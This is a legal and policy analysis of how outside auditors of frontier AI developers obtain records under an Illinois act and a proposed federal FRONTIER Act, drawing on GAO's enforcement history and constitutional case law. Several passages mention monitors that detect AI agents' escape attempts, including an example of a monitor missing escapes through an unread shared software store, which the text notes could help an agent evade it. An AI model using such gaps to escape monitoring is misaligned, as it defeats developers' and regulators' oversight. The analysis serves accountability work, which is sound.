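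Documents and interviews are the largest omission, because they make up most of a compliance auditor's work. An access log recorded the names of the 14 people who used the untested model, and examining the model's hidden layers would not have revealed them. For a compliance audit, access to the model may be the least valuable part of the right to audit. The evidence that interviews are useful comes from single cases, such as METR's conversations with OpenAI's staff in the July review.

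Researchers could adapt the auditing game to test properly whether interviews help auditors find violations. They could plant several violations in the files of a fictional company, give some teams only the files, and let other teams also question actors playing the staff. Until someone runs such a test, a legislator who wants auditors to have a right to interview staff has to rely on the long experience of financial and safety audits, which mostly favours interviews.

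### The words "reasonably necessary" and "timely"

The AI texts define an auditor's access by what her task requires, while the older American clauses on grants and contracts define it by the subject of the record.

| Text | What the reviewer may see | Required link |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 workplace safety act (grants) | Books, documents, papers and records | Pertinent to the grant |
| Current federal grant rules | Records, and staff for interviews | Pertinent to the award |
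| Contract clause in *Bowsher v. Merck* | Books, documents, papers and records | Directly pertinent to the contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | Materials, including unredacted versions of published ones | Reasonably necessary for the compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information | Reasonably necessary for the compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(e) | The same, unredacted | Reasonably necessary for the IVO's assessments and continuing monitoring |

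"Reasonably necessary" covers different records in each AI text because the tasks differ. To check a promise that staff will review every escape alert within a day, a compliance auditor under section 4(c) needs the alerts and the times staff opened them. If the auditor also asks for transcripts that triggered no alert, the developer can answer that it made no promise about those. An IVO under section 5(e) has to judge whether the monitoring is adequate, which it can hardly do without transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

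The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the compliance auditor's report to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and she could argue that a monitor that misses escapes is a poor control. A court might accept this, or it might decide that the bill means only the controls that make staff follow the framework, since the bill's example is the appointment of senior people to carry it out.

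The Illinois clause has a narrower list of what an auditor may see, but it requires the auditor to check somewhat more. Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini both describe the clause as giving access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must also check that the developer made no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has published a claim that its model cannot help to build a biological weapon, the auditor needs the test results behind that claim, even if the developer promised nothing about them in its framework.

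A necessity test is in one way stricter than the old pertinence test. A second log of the same event is pertinent to an audit, but a developer can argue that an auditor who has the first log does not need it, even though the second log is how she would find out that someone had altered the first. She also often cannot tell whether a record matters until she has read it. METR's reviewers found out how incomplete their early transcripts were only by checking them against another source. Because the test includes the word "reasonably", the auditor should not have to prove that her work would be impossible without a record. She still has to give a reason for each request, whereas an auditor of grants only has to show that the record concerns the grant.

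The federal list also omits models, training data and computing power. A model is probably a system, and training data is probably information, but Section 9 of the bill names both when it bars states from requiring developers to open them to auditors. A developer's lawyer would argue that Congress therefore left them out of the access clauses on purpose. Adding both terms to those clauses would settle the question. Computing power is neither a record nor information, so nothing in the bill obliges a developer to supply any. A developer could hand over a hundred terabytes of transcripts without giving the auditor the computing power needed to search them.

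Both federal clauses require "timely" access, but neither sets a deadline. The bill does set deadlines for other things, such as reporting an incident or answering an IVO's recommendations. Section 5(e) requires access "upon request", so the wait starts when the IVO asks, but section 4(c) gives no starting point. Wilson Sonsini's summary of the Illinois clause mentions no timing requirement.

Of the two federal reviewers, the compliance auditor is less affected by delay. It has a year's conduct to examine and can usually wait six weeks for a file, provided the developer does not delete it in the meantime. An IVO must warn the government within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Because the seven days start only with that decision, a developer that takes six weeks to produce the logs postpones the warning by six weeks without breaking any fixed deadline.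 A judge would have to decide whether six weeks is "timely" in the circumstances.

Unlike section 4, section 5 also requires an IVO's report to describe any material limitation on scope, access or information, and any limits on the IVO's ability to assess the framework thoroughly. If a developer withholds the unflagged transcripts, the government learns of it from the report within six months, without anyone having to win a lawsuit first. The IVO writes the report, so in practice it decides which limitations are material. It also has a motive to include them, because its licence may depend on showing that it pointed out a weakness.

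A compliance auditor only has to describe her methods and "the nature of the information reviewed". She could accurately list 40 documents she reviewed without mentioning another that the developer refused to show her. An auditor who hopes to keep the client may well prefer to leave out the refusal. Congress could fix this by repeating the sentence from section 5(e) in section 4(c). Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend that internal auditors who cannot see technical evidence offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

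### GAO and Merck's cost records

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983) shows how much an auditor's access can depend on a few words. Merck, a drug company, had sold medicines to the Defense Department and the Veterans Administration under four fixed-price contracts. As federal law required, each contract let the Comptroller General examine the company's "directly pertinent" records involving transactions related to the contract. In 1974 GAO demanded Merck's cost records to judge whether the prices were reasonable, and Merck went to court.

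The Court let GAO see records of the drugs' manufacturing costs, such as materials and labour. It did not let GAO see records of research and development, marketing and promotion, distribution, or administrative costs, except where Merck had included them in the cost of the products. In the Court's view, Congress wanted to help the government detect waste but also to protect contractors from a broad inspection of their private business.

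This was a serious loss for an auditor examining a drug company. Suppose a pill sells for $1 and costs 10 cents to make. GAO could confirm the 10 cents but couldn't find out how the other 90 cents was divided among research, advertising and profit, which is what someone judging the price would most want to know. The dispute also took about nine years.

A frontier developer also has many records that relate only indirectly to any one model. One system may monitor the agents of every model in the company, and one security team may protect all the weights. If an AI law used the words "directly pertinent", a developer could argue that these shared records do not directly concern the model under audit. Grant law uses "pertinent" without "directly", so *Bowsher v. Merck* does not settle what the word covers there. A grantee could still cite the case to argue that an access clause has limits and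 does not extend to general overheads.

The words "reasonably necessary" would have served GAO better in this case, but GAO would have won on them only if Congress had also given it, in writing, the task of judging whether a drug's price is reasonable. An auditor with that task needs to know what the company spent on research. Likewise, a narrow description of the audit in the AI texts narrows the auditor's access. A developer that wanted to keep its shared monitoring logs private could lobby to narrow the auditor's duties without seeking any change to the access clause.

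### Who decides what is necessary

None of these texts specifies who decides whether a record qualifies. Section 4(c) provides that the auditor "shall be granted" access but does not specify who judges whether she needs it. Under section 5(e), the IVO makes the request, but the developer must grant it only if the information is in fact reasonably necessary. The Illinois clause uses the same standard and, as the two law firms summarize it, does not assign the decision to anyone. The grant clauses also leave open who decides whether a record is pertinent.

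In practice the developer first decides what an auditor can see, because it holds the records. A judge may decide later, if a government lawyer thinks the dispute is worth suing over. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's Attorney General may enforce the Illinois act, so an auditor cannot sue under it. GAO's auditors had a stronger position with most grantees, who knew they could lose their funding. But they had to argue over every category of cost with Merck, which had already delivered its drugs at a fixed price.

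An IVO has support beyond the clause itself, because its licence depends on following a plan of methods that the Under Secretary has approved. Suppose the plan requires reading a random sample of 10,000 transcripts that set off no alert, and a developer objects that the sample is unnecessary. The IVO can answer that the government has approved the method and may revoke the IVO's licence for abandoning it. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could list the records that every IVO has to examine. A judge would still make the final decision, but would have an official finding to start from.

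A compliance auditor has no approved plan or government list to cite, only generally accepted auditing practice, which hardly exists yet for AI developers. Most companies under the bill would have no other reviewer, so most disputes over what an auditor needs to see would involve compliance auditors, who have the least to support their requests.

Letting the auditor alone decide what she needs would create a different problem. She might request the weights of every model out of caution, or run up costs on records she never reads, and the company could not refuse even a plainly excessive request. Internal auditors have something close to this power, since the professional standards that Gomez and colleagues cite expect them to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. But they work inside the company's own security and report to its board, while an outside auditor may examine a competitor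 the following month. A statute could instead treat a request as necessary if the auditor gives a written reason tying it to her task, and require the developer to hand over the record unless it can show that the reason is wrong. Under this test, the developer would clearly have to hand over the 10,000 transcripts, but it could refuse a request for every model's weights in an audit of board minutes.

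## Trade secrets, confidentiality and constitutional limits

Anyone who can read a developer's records can also leak them, and rivals would pay for the training methods they contain. A statute can require inspection and still protect this material by restricting where auditors read it, what they take away and who sees their reports. But each restriction also limits the audit, and companies that want to hide faults will ask for the same restrictions.

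### What developers may forbid

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers impose security protocols on both compliance auditors and IVOs, but would give developers much more freedom with compliance auditors.

| | Compliance auditor (section 4) | IVO (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the terms | None stated | "Reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" |
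| What the terms may protect | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Terms named in the bill | Limits on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials; reading on the premises; confidentiality | Confidentiality |

"Narrowly tailored" is a term from constitutional law that roughly means a measure may go no further than its purpose requires. A developer that barred an IVO from taking any notes would have to explain why it could not check the notes for source code when the IVO left. A compliance auditor cannot demand that explanation, because the bill explicitly allows developers to limit an auditor's note-taking. The auditor could still argue that terms that make the records useless amount to a denial of access, and a court might agree.

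Very large developers need both reviewers, so a company could let its IVO copy a log but forbid its compliance auditor to copy the same one. A log that contains a working attack on hospital software is dangerous, but it is not obviously the developer's trade secret. Read strictly, the IVO clause in section 5 would not let the developer stop an IVO from taking that log away on a laptop. The Under Secretary's rules on handling sensitive information might cover this. Congress could also add cybersecurity and public safety to section 5, and apply "narrowly tailored" to both sections.

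The Illinois General Assembly gave developers almost the same powers over auditors as section 4 would, and expressly left the list of permitted terms open-ended.

Whether a confidentiality term defeats the audit depends on the record. An auditor loses very little by reading a 60-page risk policy in a locked room. Reading 10,000 transcripts there, at an average of only 1,000 words each, would take her about 670 hours at 250 words a minute, or 17 working weeks. On-site reading is then acceptable only if she can run search and analysis software on the developer's machines. A rule that the developer's staff must inspect her notes each evening causes a different problem, because the company learns what she suspects while she is still investigating.

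Terms that forbid an auditor to keep anything are hard to reconcile with another part of the Illinois act, which protects auditors' "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" from public records requests if the state obtains them. One compromise is a sealed archive, in which the developer stores the auditor's working papers on its own premises. The auditor leaves with only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change to it.

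Confidentiality terms can also keep an auditor from speaking to officials. The bill lets an IVO refer any violation of section 5 to the Attorney General, but it has no similar provision for compliance auditors. A contract could not stop a compliance auditor from including what the statute requires in her report, but it might stop her from telling the government what the developer later redacted.

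### Secure rooms and secure enclaves

Courts in patent cases often deal with a similar conflict, because one company's experts must read a rival's source code. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order under which the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. The other side's experts can search the code there but cannot copy it, though they may request limited printouts. A secure room for AI auditors could work similarly, with access to logs and test results as well as code.

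Brundage and colleagues propose that only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, they suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. The auditors would then need to know who had built and instructed that system, because a summary by the developer's own model is still evidence from the company under audit.

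A developer that hosts an audit on its own machines can damage the auditor's work, even by accident. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the publishers' lawyers search training data on virtual machines that it ran. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results on one of these machines. They did not claim that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account of the cause. An audit clause should therefore require the developer to back up the auditor's work and forbid its staff to open or change it.

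A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the person running the machine is not supposed to be able to read it. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about biological weapons and the developer has an unreleased model. The auditor doesn't want the developer to train on the questions, and the developer doesn't want the auditor to have the model's weights. They first agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and report only a score. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed statement of the program's fingerprint. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, and only then send the keys that decrypt the weights and the questions. The auditor gets the score, and neither side sees the other's secret.

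The enclave shows that the agreed program ran, but not that the developer supplied the model its staff use. To check this, the auditor has to compare the fingerprint of the weights with the one in the release records. An enclave also does not help with interviews or board minutes.

Tests of enclaves for this purpose are still at an early stage. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. This suggests the procedure works, but not that it works for the largest models or against a company that wants to cheat. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory of machines they controlled. A developer that hosts the enclave would have the same control, so the auditor's questions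 are more exposed than the developer's weights. A statute should permit enclaves but not depend on them, since secure rooms already work for most records.

### Redaction and review

The Illinois act and the federal bill both require the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds that differ between the act and the bill.

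A report might state, "The monitor missed 9 of 40 escapes because it does not read messages in the shared software store." The second half of that sentence would help an attacker or another agent avoid the monitor, while the first half would mainly embarrass the company. Section 5 allows redactions in an IVO's report "only to the extent reasonably necessary", so the developer should have to publish the first half. Section 4 has no such limit for a compliance report, and it lets the developer redact to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which include the monitor and nearly everything else the auditor examines. Illinois omits this ground and allows only redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

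The bill provides for review of redactions only in IVO reports. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must examine it within 30 days and may read the full report privately. Journalists, researchers and the IVO itself cannot ask for a review. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction excessive, although a developer that leaves it in place would presumably be breaking the publication rule. For compliance reports, the Under Secretary may write standards for justifying redactions but does not have to.

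Review by an official is only possible if the official can get the full text, and the two laws differ widely on that.

| Reader | Illinois audit report | Federal compliance report | Federal IVO report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted |
| Agency in charge | Redacted | Redacted, but see below | Full, at the same time as the developer |
| Attorney General | Redacted | Redacted | Full, on request |
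| Participating state attorneys general | Not applicable | Redacted | Redacted, perhaps full |

The federal rules on compliance reports appear to conflict. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary a redacted report on request, but another requires a developer that redacts any publication under section 4 to send her an unredacted copy. The two are consistent if the second is a separate duty, which is probably the better reading, but a developer could argue that the first prevails because it was written specifically for audit reports. The Attorney General, who would have to sue, gets only the redacted version unless the Under Secretary shares her unredacted copy. The rules for state attorneys general are also unclear. One subsection lets them opt in to receive the complete reports that IVOs submit, but another has developers send them redacted ones.

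DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, and the text of the Illinois act supports this. A developer must send its redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General, and must then give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request". The words "with redactions" are hard to read as covering an unredacted report. But on that reading the second duty adds nothing to the first, which suggests that the drafters may have meant to give officials more than the public gets.

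The act exempts from public requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General. This exemption is a weak basis for claiming that the state can demand such reports. A state lawyer could argue that legislators would not protect a document the state could never obtain, but the state might obtain one in a lawsuit or from a developer that hands it over voluntarily, and the exemption covers those cases.

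Illinois officials may therefore have to judge a company from an audit report that the company has edited. If the report says that staff used an untested model but the developer redacts how many did and for how long, the state cannot tell a paperwork error from serious misconduct. The auditor could help by stating in the public version whether the redactions hide anything important to her conclusions, as METR did in its July review, but the act does not require this. It would be better to amend the act so that the agency and the Attorney General receive the full report, which an existing exemption would keep confidential.

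### Freedom of information

Regulators can keep secrets only if the public cannot demand them under freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports and supporting materials that developers or IVOs disclose to the Under Secretary under section 5. The exemption does not mention copies the Attorney General obtains. It also leaves out everything under section 4, including unredacted compliance reports, incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use. The general exemption for confidential commercial information would protect much of this, but officials would have to apply it request by request.

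Even the exemption for IVO reports may have a drafting fault. Since 2009, a new statute that withholds records has had to cite a particular paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act, and the bill cites only the section. A requester could therefore argue that the exemption fails. A court might well follow Congress's obvious intention instead, but citing the paragraph would remove the doubt.

The public generally cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records that stay with a developer. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors asked for the raw data behind a federally funded study of diabetes treatments, whose findings they disputed. Private researchers held the data. The government was entitled to inspect them and to take permanent custody, but had done neither. The Supreme Court held that federal funding and a right of access did not make the data agency records, because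 an agency must create or obtain a document before the public can request it.

By the same reasoning, a developer's logs would not become public records just because officials could inspect them. If officials read 300 transcripts on the developer's premises and take copies of ten back to Washington, only those ten copies are agency records. A journalist could request them, and the agency would have to release them unless an exemption applied. Officials who don't trust the exemption may avoid taking copies, which would leave the government without evidence it later needs.

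The two dissenting justices in *Forsham* objected that the government could rely on data the public could not check. Congress partly agreed in 1998. Agencies must now obtain a grantee's research data on request if the government used the published findings to make a rule or order with legal force. Congress could give the public a similar right to audit evidence, but it would have to do so expressly.

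### Is an outside audit a government search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. It does not ordinarily restrain private parties, but it could apply to an auditor whom the developer hires and pays if the government is sufficiently involved in the audit. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, and allowed them to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the tests that were optional for the railways, because the government had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way, it could obtain the results, and employees were not free to refuse.

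An IVO has several of the same features. The statute would compel the developer to admit it, the government would license it, and its full report would go to the Under Secretary. The Illinois audit resembles *Skinner* less, since the developer sets the security terms and the state sees only a redacted report. Against this, securities law has long required public companies to hire outside accountants, and courts do not generally treat their audits as government searches. A court could rule either way on IVOs, so a careful drafter should assume that the Fourth Amendment applies.

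That assumption would not make audits unlawful. In *Skinner* the Court upheld all the tests, even without warrants or suspicion of any particular employee, because railway safety mattered greatly and alcohol and drugs disappear from the blood while officials wait for a warrant. Catastrophic risk is at least as serious a reason as railway safety. But the argument about disappearing evidence is weaker for AI logs if the law already requires developers to keep them, because a short delay would not destroy them.

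In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot, with no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before suffering a penalty. The Court said that an administrative subpoena, which the hotelier could challenge, would be enough, and that officers who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the register. A statutory duty on AI developers to keep logs is therefore much easier to defend constitutionally than a right to read them on demand.

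The FRONTIER Act does not provide for neutral review before a developer must comply with a demand. A developer could contest the demand once the Attorney General sued for penalties, and a judge would decide before it paid anything. But the penalties could grow by up to $1 million a day during the dispute, so a developer that objected in good faith and lost after 60 days could owe up to $60 million. The developer would argue that *Patel* forbids this kind of pressure. The government could reply that money penalties imposed by a judge are very different from the on-the-spot arrest that hotel operators risked in *Patel*.

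The government could also invoke the exception for closely regulated industries, which lets officials inspect without prior review if the law limits when and how they do it. *Patel* makes that difficult because the Court counted only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they were licensed and subject to health rules, and frontier AI has a much shorter regulatory history than hotels. Congress could avoid the dispute by giving developers a few days to object, suspending penalties until a neutral official decides, and requiring developers to preserve the records in the meantime.

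### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected when the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess rivals' applications.

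The result depended on whether the statute guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. It did so for trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, so using or disclosing them could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee outside those dates, and after September 1978 it also knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not have the law blocked.

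*Monsanto* supports inspection over publication. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and an auditor who must keep it confidential need not reveal it to them. A statute should impose that duty on the auditor, because under section 4 it would depend on whatever contract the developer wrote. *Monsanto* also gives lawmakers a reason to be careful about promising confidentiality. If Congress exempted IVO reports from disclosure and a later Congress published the old ones, developers could claim compensation, as Monsanto did for the middle period.

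Developers can answer that Monsanto received something in exchange. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A developer would say that building software, like selling raisins, is an ordinary business. But a legislature that regulates only models capable of catastrophic harm has a good argument that *Monsanto* is the closer precedent, because those models are dangerous, as pesticides are.

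Requiring developers to let auditors into their offices raises a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. An auditor working at a developer's office might spend longer there. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections that are a condition of a permit or similar benefit, and the bill's registration requirement might qualify AI audits for it. Remote audits would avoid most of the problem but would be somewhat less secure.

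xAI has raised the takings argument against AB 2013, the Californian law on training-data summaries. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that data sets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract. xAI had not claimed, for example, that its data sets were unusual in size or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains.

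The ruling is preliminary, and xAI could plead its trade secrets in more detail. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* warns that forced publication could still be a taking and that AB 2013 covers systems released before its enactment, whose developers had no warning. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's claim harder to believe. An audit law could avoid the objection about past conduct by covering only records made after it takes effect, but it would then miss how developers trained the models already in use.

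*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological and similar weapons, but that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done so. A confidential audit could check this with much less risk to trade secrets than a detailed public list of the data, because the auditor could search the data and publish only her conclusions.

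### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that X Corp. would probably win its challenge to those requirements. It reasoned that the requirements made companies take positions on controversial subjects, so the state had to meet the strictest constitutional test and probably could not.

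In November 2026, the same court made a related distinction in another preliminary ruling, on a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, treating those figures as factual commercial speech. It found that the rules on supply-chain emissions and on reports about climate-related financial risk probably violate the First Amendment.

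Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech, which the state may compel more easily than other speech. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges who heard xAI's appeal on 18 November seemed sceptical of the company and cited decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. The court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the March order is the latest decision.

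Audit access is less exposed to these cases than publication is, because a developer that lets an auditor read existing logs is not stating an opinion to anyone. Publishing a compliance finding, such as "14 people used the model before its test," also looks fairly safe, because it is a fact about the company's own operations, like its emissions. An IVO's verdict that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is much closer to the climate-risk reports. The FRONTIER Act would make developers post that verdict and a summary of the findings on their own websites, even if they thought the IVO was wrong.

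A government lawyer could argue in the rule's defense that the report is clearly the IVO's work and that the developer may publish a reply beside it. The summary is harder to defend because the developer has to write it. Congress could avoid most of the problem by having the Under Secretary publish the redacted report and the IVO write the summary.

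## What happens when a developer refuses access

GAO has had a legal right to see federal agencies' records since 1921, but until 1980 it could not sue an agency that refused and had to negotiate instead. An AI developer that wanted to obstruct an auditor could use most of the tactics GAO faced in those years. GAO's campaign for stronger powers also produced some evidence about what makes organisations cooperate.

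### Refusals, delays and summaries

Keller (1972), in *Statement of Robert F. Keller*, told a House subcommittee that the Internal Revenue Service had stopped some of GAO's reviews by withholding tax records. The service argued that tax administration could never be GAO's official business. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank accounts, had to undergo an annual GAO audit but opened only its own housekeeping records. It withheld its examiners' reports on the banks, without which GAO could not judge how much the corporation might have to pay out. An AI developer could likewise accept an audit but define its scope too narrowly to include the monitoring logs.

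Agencies delayed more often than they refused. In February 1977 GAO asked the Department of Agriculture for the prices that rice millers paid farmers, which helped determine $128 million in federal payments. Staats (1978) reports in *Federal Accounting and Auditing Act of 1978* that the department took about a year to acknowledge GAO's right to the figures and then supplied them in a limited form. From January to April 1978, GAO tried to obtain a report evaluating a joint Army and Air Force test of attack helicopters, but officials replied that it was not final. In March, officials from both services had cited the same report to a Senate subcommittee as evidence that the test had gone well.

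Staats thought partial access could be more troublesome than a flat refusal, because GAO spent months negotiating and still could not reach firm conclusions. When GAO reviewed how the immigration service had investigated alleged Nazi war criminals, it negotiated for seven months. The CIA and FBI then gave GAO summaries they had written themselves, and GAO could not assure Congress that its findings were complete.

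Staats described more cases the following year, when the Senate was considering a similar bill, S. 1878. NASA offered to screen its papers before GAO saw them and to hold back informal ones. GAO rejected the offer and got the papers about nine months after first asking. A White House refusal stopped an audit of appointments to the Metric Board altogether. According to *Statement of Elmer B. Staats* (1979), the most frequent delays had no stated reason. Officials would reply that a request was going through channels, or mention possible problems, which gave GAO no objection to answer. A developer's legal department could delay auditors in the same way under a law that requires only "timely" access.

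GAO wanted the power to seek a court order if an agency did not open its records within 20 days of a formal request. It also wanted the power to subpoena contractors, grantees and other outside bodies. GAO's *Comments on H.R. 24, 96th Congress* (1979) argued that these powers would cut out unproductive negotiation, though GAO would still talk to agencies before suing them. GAO recommended approval of the bill in March 1980, in its *Comments on H.R. 24* (1980), and the new powers became law on 3 April.

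### The subpoenas GAO never issued

GAO already had subpoena power in a few fields. Since December 1975 it had been able to subpoena energy companies to check the information they gave the government. By May 1978 it had obtained information from 68 companies and examined the books of 32 at their offices, all without issuing a subpoena. Staats gave the same figures 17 months later, so either the work had stopped or the figures were out of date.

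One GAO review covered the 20 largest holders of federal coal leases, whose estimates of their reserves were highly confidential. Several resisted at first, and officials at several companies admitted that they handed over the information only because they expected GAO to get it eventually. Alyeska, which represented the owners of the trans-Alaskan pipeline, never accepted GAO's authority but supplied the information GAO requested.

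Staats was asking Congress for more power, and he could not compare the energy companies with similar ones that faced no subpoena. The admissions are better evidence than the count of 68 because they concern the companies' reasons for complying. They suggest that a subpoena power can work mainly as a threat.

Other organisations were willing to cooperate but wanted legal protection first. Grantees' lawyers sometimes asked GAO for a formal statement of its authority before releasing anything, which caused delays. An engineer at an AI company who has signed a confidentiality agreement might want similar protection, and a clear statute would provide it.

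### How GAO enforces its rights

The 1980 law is now section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. It sets separate procedures for federal agencies and for everyone else.

Suppose an agency has not produced a file within a reasonable time, and on 1 March the Comptroller General sends the agency head a written request stating his authority and his reason. The agency head has until 21 March to describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it. If GAO still cannot inspect the file, it may report the refusal to the President, the budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. If it reports on 22 March, it can sue after another 20 days, from about 12 April.

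The President or the budget director can block the suit during those 20 days by certifying that certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would cover the record and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Neither official can delegate this decision. GAO also cannot sue over foreign intelligence activities or records that another statute specifically withholds from it. If an agency disobeys a court order to produce a record, the court may punish it for contempt.

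GAO can subpoena a company or other outside body without the two waiting periods. The subpoena must identify the record and GAO's authority to inspect it. If the company refuses, GAO can sue in the federal district where the company does business, and the court can again punish disobedience as contempt. But GAO may subpoena a record only if a law or the company's own agreement already gives GAO access to it.

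GAO therefore could not use section 716 to inspect the logs of a developer that has no federal grant or contract. The FRONTIER Act would not change this. It would require GAO to report each year on the independence of IVOs, but would not give it the right to see their contracts or fees. GAO could get any records the Under Secretary had collected, since they would be agency records. The IVOs would have to provide anything else voluntarily.

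### When GAO finally sued

GAO first used its power to sue in 2002 and lost. The year before, President Bush had set up a task force on energy policy under Vice President Dick Cheney, and two Democratic congressmen had asked GAO to find out whom the task force was meeting. Cheney's office released some cost records and the names of six staff members but denied that GAO had any right to investigate. GAO dropped its demand for minutes and notes, followed the steps in section 716, and received no certification blocking the suit.

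In *Walker v. Cheney*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the Comptroller General's suit without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own. The judge held that the Comptroller General had suffered none, either personally or as an agent of Congress. He also noted that neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena for the information or authorised the suit. The ruling came in December 2002, about 17 months after the Comptroller General's written demand to Cheney.

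GAO (2003) called the decision wrong. It maintained that the chairs of two Senate committees and two subcommittees had asked it to pursue the investigation. It also objected that private citizens now had more power than the Comptroller General to get information from the executive branch. GAO still did not appeal, because the case would have taken several more years and private parties were already suing for much of the same information. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage.

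Congress responded in 2017 by adding a paragraph to section 716 that expressly authorises GAO to sue for records and requires courts to recognise that authority. This addresses the judge's point about authorisation. But the injury requirement comes from the Constitution, and Congress cannot abolish it by statute, so another court might dismiss the next case too.

Delays continued after GAO got its powers. GAO (2010) wrote that most agencies cooperated well, but that the FBI had taken seven months to provide nine of the 23 documents GAO wanted for one review. GAO also asked two states for access to hiring databases, on the grounds that these were grantees' records, but the states refused after the federal health department advised them not to respond.

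Energy companies gave in when threatened with a subpoena, while federal agencies often kept stalling after 1980. This is most likely because the companies expected to lose in court and the agencies did not. Like the companies, AI developers may object that a demand is too broad, but they cannot argue that it upsets the balance between Congress and the President. A power to compel access would therefore probably work better on them than GAO's experience with agencies suggests.

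Congress also tried a reporting requirement on the Department of Homeland Security, which had been slow to answer GAO's requests since it opened in 2003. Every quarter, the department had to report each request for records that it had not granted within 20 days and each request for an interview that it had not granted within seven. By June 2010 it had rewritten its rules for dealing with GAO, though Congress had also pressed it in other ways, so the reports may not be the only cause. A quarterly list of unanswered requests would take a developer very little work, and would reveal unexplained delays that rarely justify a lawsuit.

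### Who can act against an AI developer

A private auditor who sued for access would also need standing. An IVO might argue that the refusal injured it by endangering its licence, but a compliance auditor whose client paid her in full would have a harder time showing an injury. The government can sue to enforce its own laws without this difficulty, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave the lawsuits to government lawyers. The weakness of this approach is that an auditor's access depends on whether an elected or politically appointed official wants to sue.

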